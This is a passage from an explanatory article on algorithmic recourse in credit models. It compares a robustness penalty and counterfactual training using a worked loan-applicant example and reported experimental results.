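Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise this approach because it tends to make models very sensitive to features people can change. They want recommendations that still work if the person's situation differs slightly from what the lender recorded. For example, an applicant may save the required amount, but her working hours may fall while she does so.

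The recourse that requires the smallest change ends exactly on the boundary, so even a tiny shift for the worse can invalidate it. Our applicant needs an ℓ2 change of 0.20 to reach approval. To allow for an error of 0.10 in any direction, she has to move 0.30.

The allowance grows if the model also relies on a feature she can't change. Suppose the lender adds age with a weight of 12 and adjusts the constant to keep her score at −1. The length of the weight vector rises from 5 to 13, so an error of 0.10 can now lower her score by 1.3 instead of 0.5. She can still raise her score only through income and savings, so the reliable change is 2.3/5 = 0.46.

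Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore add a penalty to the training loss:

R(x) = μ₁ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |h(x + δ) − h(x) − δ · ∇h(x)| + μ₂ · ‖m ⊙ ∇h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the model's output, and m selects the features that people can't change. The first part penalises curvature around each person, so that a straight-line approximation stays accurate. The second part penalises reliance on the selected features. μ₁ and μ₂ set the weight of each part.

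In the age example, removing the weight of 12 raises the distance for an attacker who can lie about any feature from 1/13 (0.077) to 0.20. The applicant needs a change of 0.20 to income and savings under both models. The lender gains robustness without raising her recourse cost, because the attacker had been using a feature she could not use for recourse.

They tested the penalty on five datasets, one of them partly simulated, with both linear models and neural networks. It increased the share of people for whom they found robust recourse by up to 100%, usually at a similar or lower cost than under ordinary training. Accuracy fell by up to 3% on two of the datasets and didn't fall on the other three. Training only on features that people could change also made robust recourse easier to find, but often led to poor predictions. Ross and colleagues' method was very effective at producing low-cost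 recourse, while the penalty was generally better at making robust recourse possible.

These results don't show that people who followed the recommendations improved. Ben can change his largest balance just as Ana can change her total debt, but changing the largest balance doesn't help people repay. To discourage Ben's route, the lender would therefore have to add the largest balance to the features that m selects, even though people can change it.

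### Counterfactual training

The objective of counterfactual training, the method of Altmeyer and colleagues, has four parts:

min over θ of L(θ, x, y) + λ_div · [s(x′) − s(x⁺)] + λ_adv · L(θ, x′_ε, y) + λ_reg · ridge

Here x′ is a finished counterfactual, x⁺ is a real member of the target class, and s is the score the model gives to that class. The second term, which pushes counterfactuals towards real data, lowers the score of x′ and raises that of x⁺. The ridge term keeps the scores from growing too large.

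The third term, the adversarial part, trains the model to keep the original decision at x′_ε, the last point in the search at which every feature has changed by less than ε. If the search moves our applicant to the boundary in ten equal steps and ε is 0.10, x′_ε is the sixth step, at an income of 0.472 and savings of 0.546. The same search produces both her counterfactual and an adversarial example.

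When certain features had to stay fixed, the average cost of a valid counterfactual fell by 18.5% across nine datasets. That average includes four artificial datasets, where costs fell by 5% to 43%, and MNIST, where they rose by 35%. On the four real tabular datasets, costs fell by 24% on average, but the results ranged from a 66% fall on Give Me Some Credit to an 18% rise on the credit card data, so the average is a weak basis for predicting the result for a new lender.

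The costs also exclude people for whom the search failed. With age held fixed, the share of searches that succeeded fell from 99% to 70% on Adult and from 100% to 74% on the credit card data. A small change in average cost means little when the average excludes more than a quarter of people. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that longer searches would find more counterfactuals. On Give Me Some Credit, the share fell only from 100% to 97%, so failed searches are unlikely to explain the 66% reduction, but accuracy on unperturbed data fell substantially.

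Altmeyer and colleagues chose a weak baseline, natural training, to isolate the effect of their method. They also trained models with only the adversarial part of the method, which is close to fixed-radius training, and found that this often made counterfactuals more plausible on real tabular data. They did not compare against IAAT or MMA.

Two problems can arise even when age is protected. Altmeyer and colleagues warn that a feature people can change may be a proxy for one they can't. A lender could also shift the model towards features that are harder for some groups to change, such as education.

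If the lender knows that moving debt between accounts doesn't help people repay, it can build this into all three methods, with different effects. Ross and colleagues' objective would no longer reward the model for approving Ben after his transfer, though the model could still use his largest balance to improve its predictions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' penalty would directly discourage the model from using that balance. Counterfactual training would treat the balance as fixed, which should make the model rely on it less, but the same protection failed for age on Give Me Some Credit.
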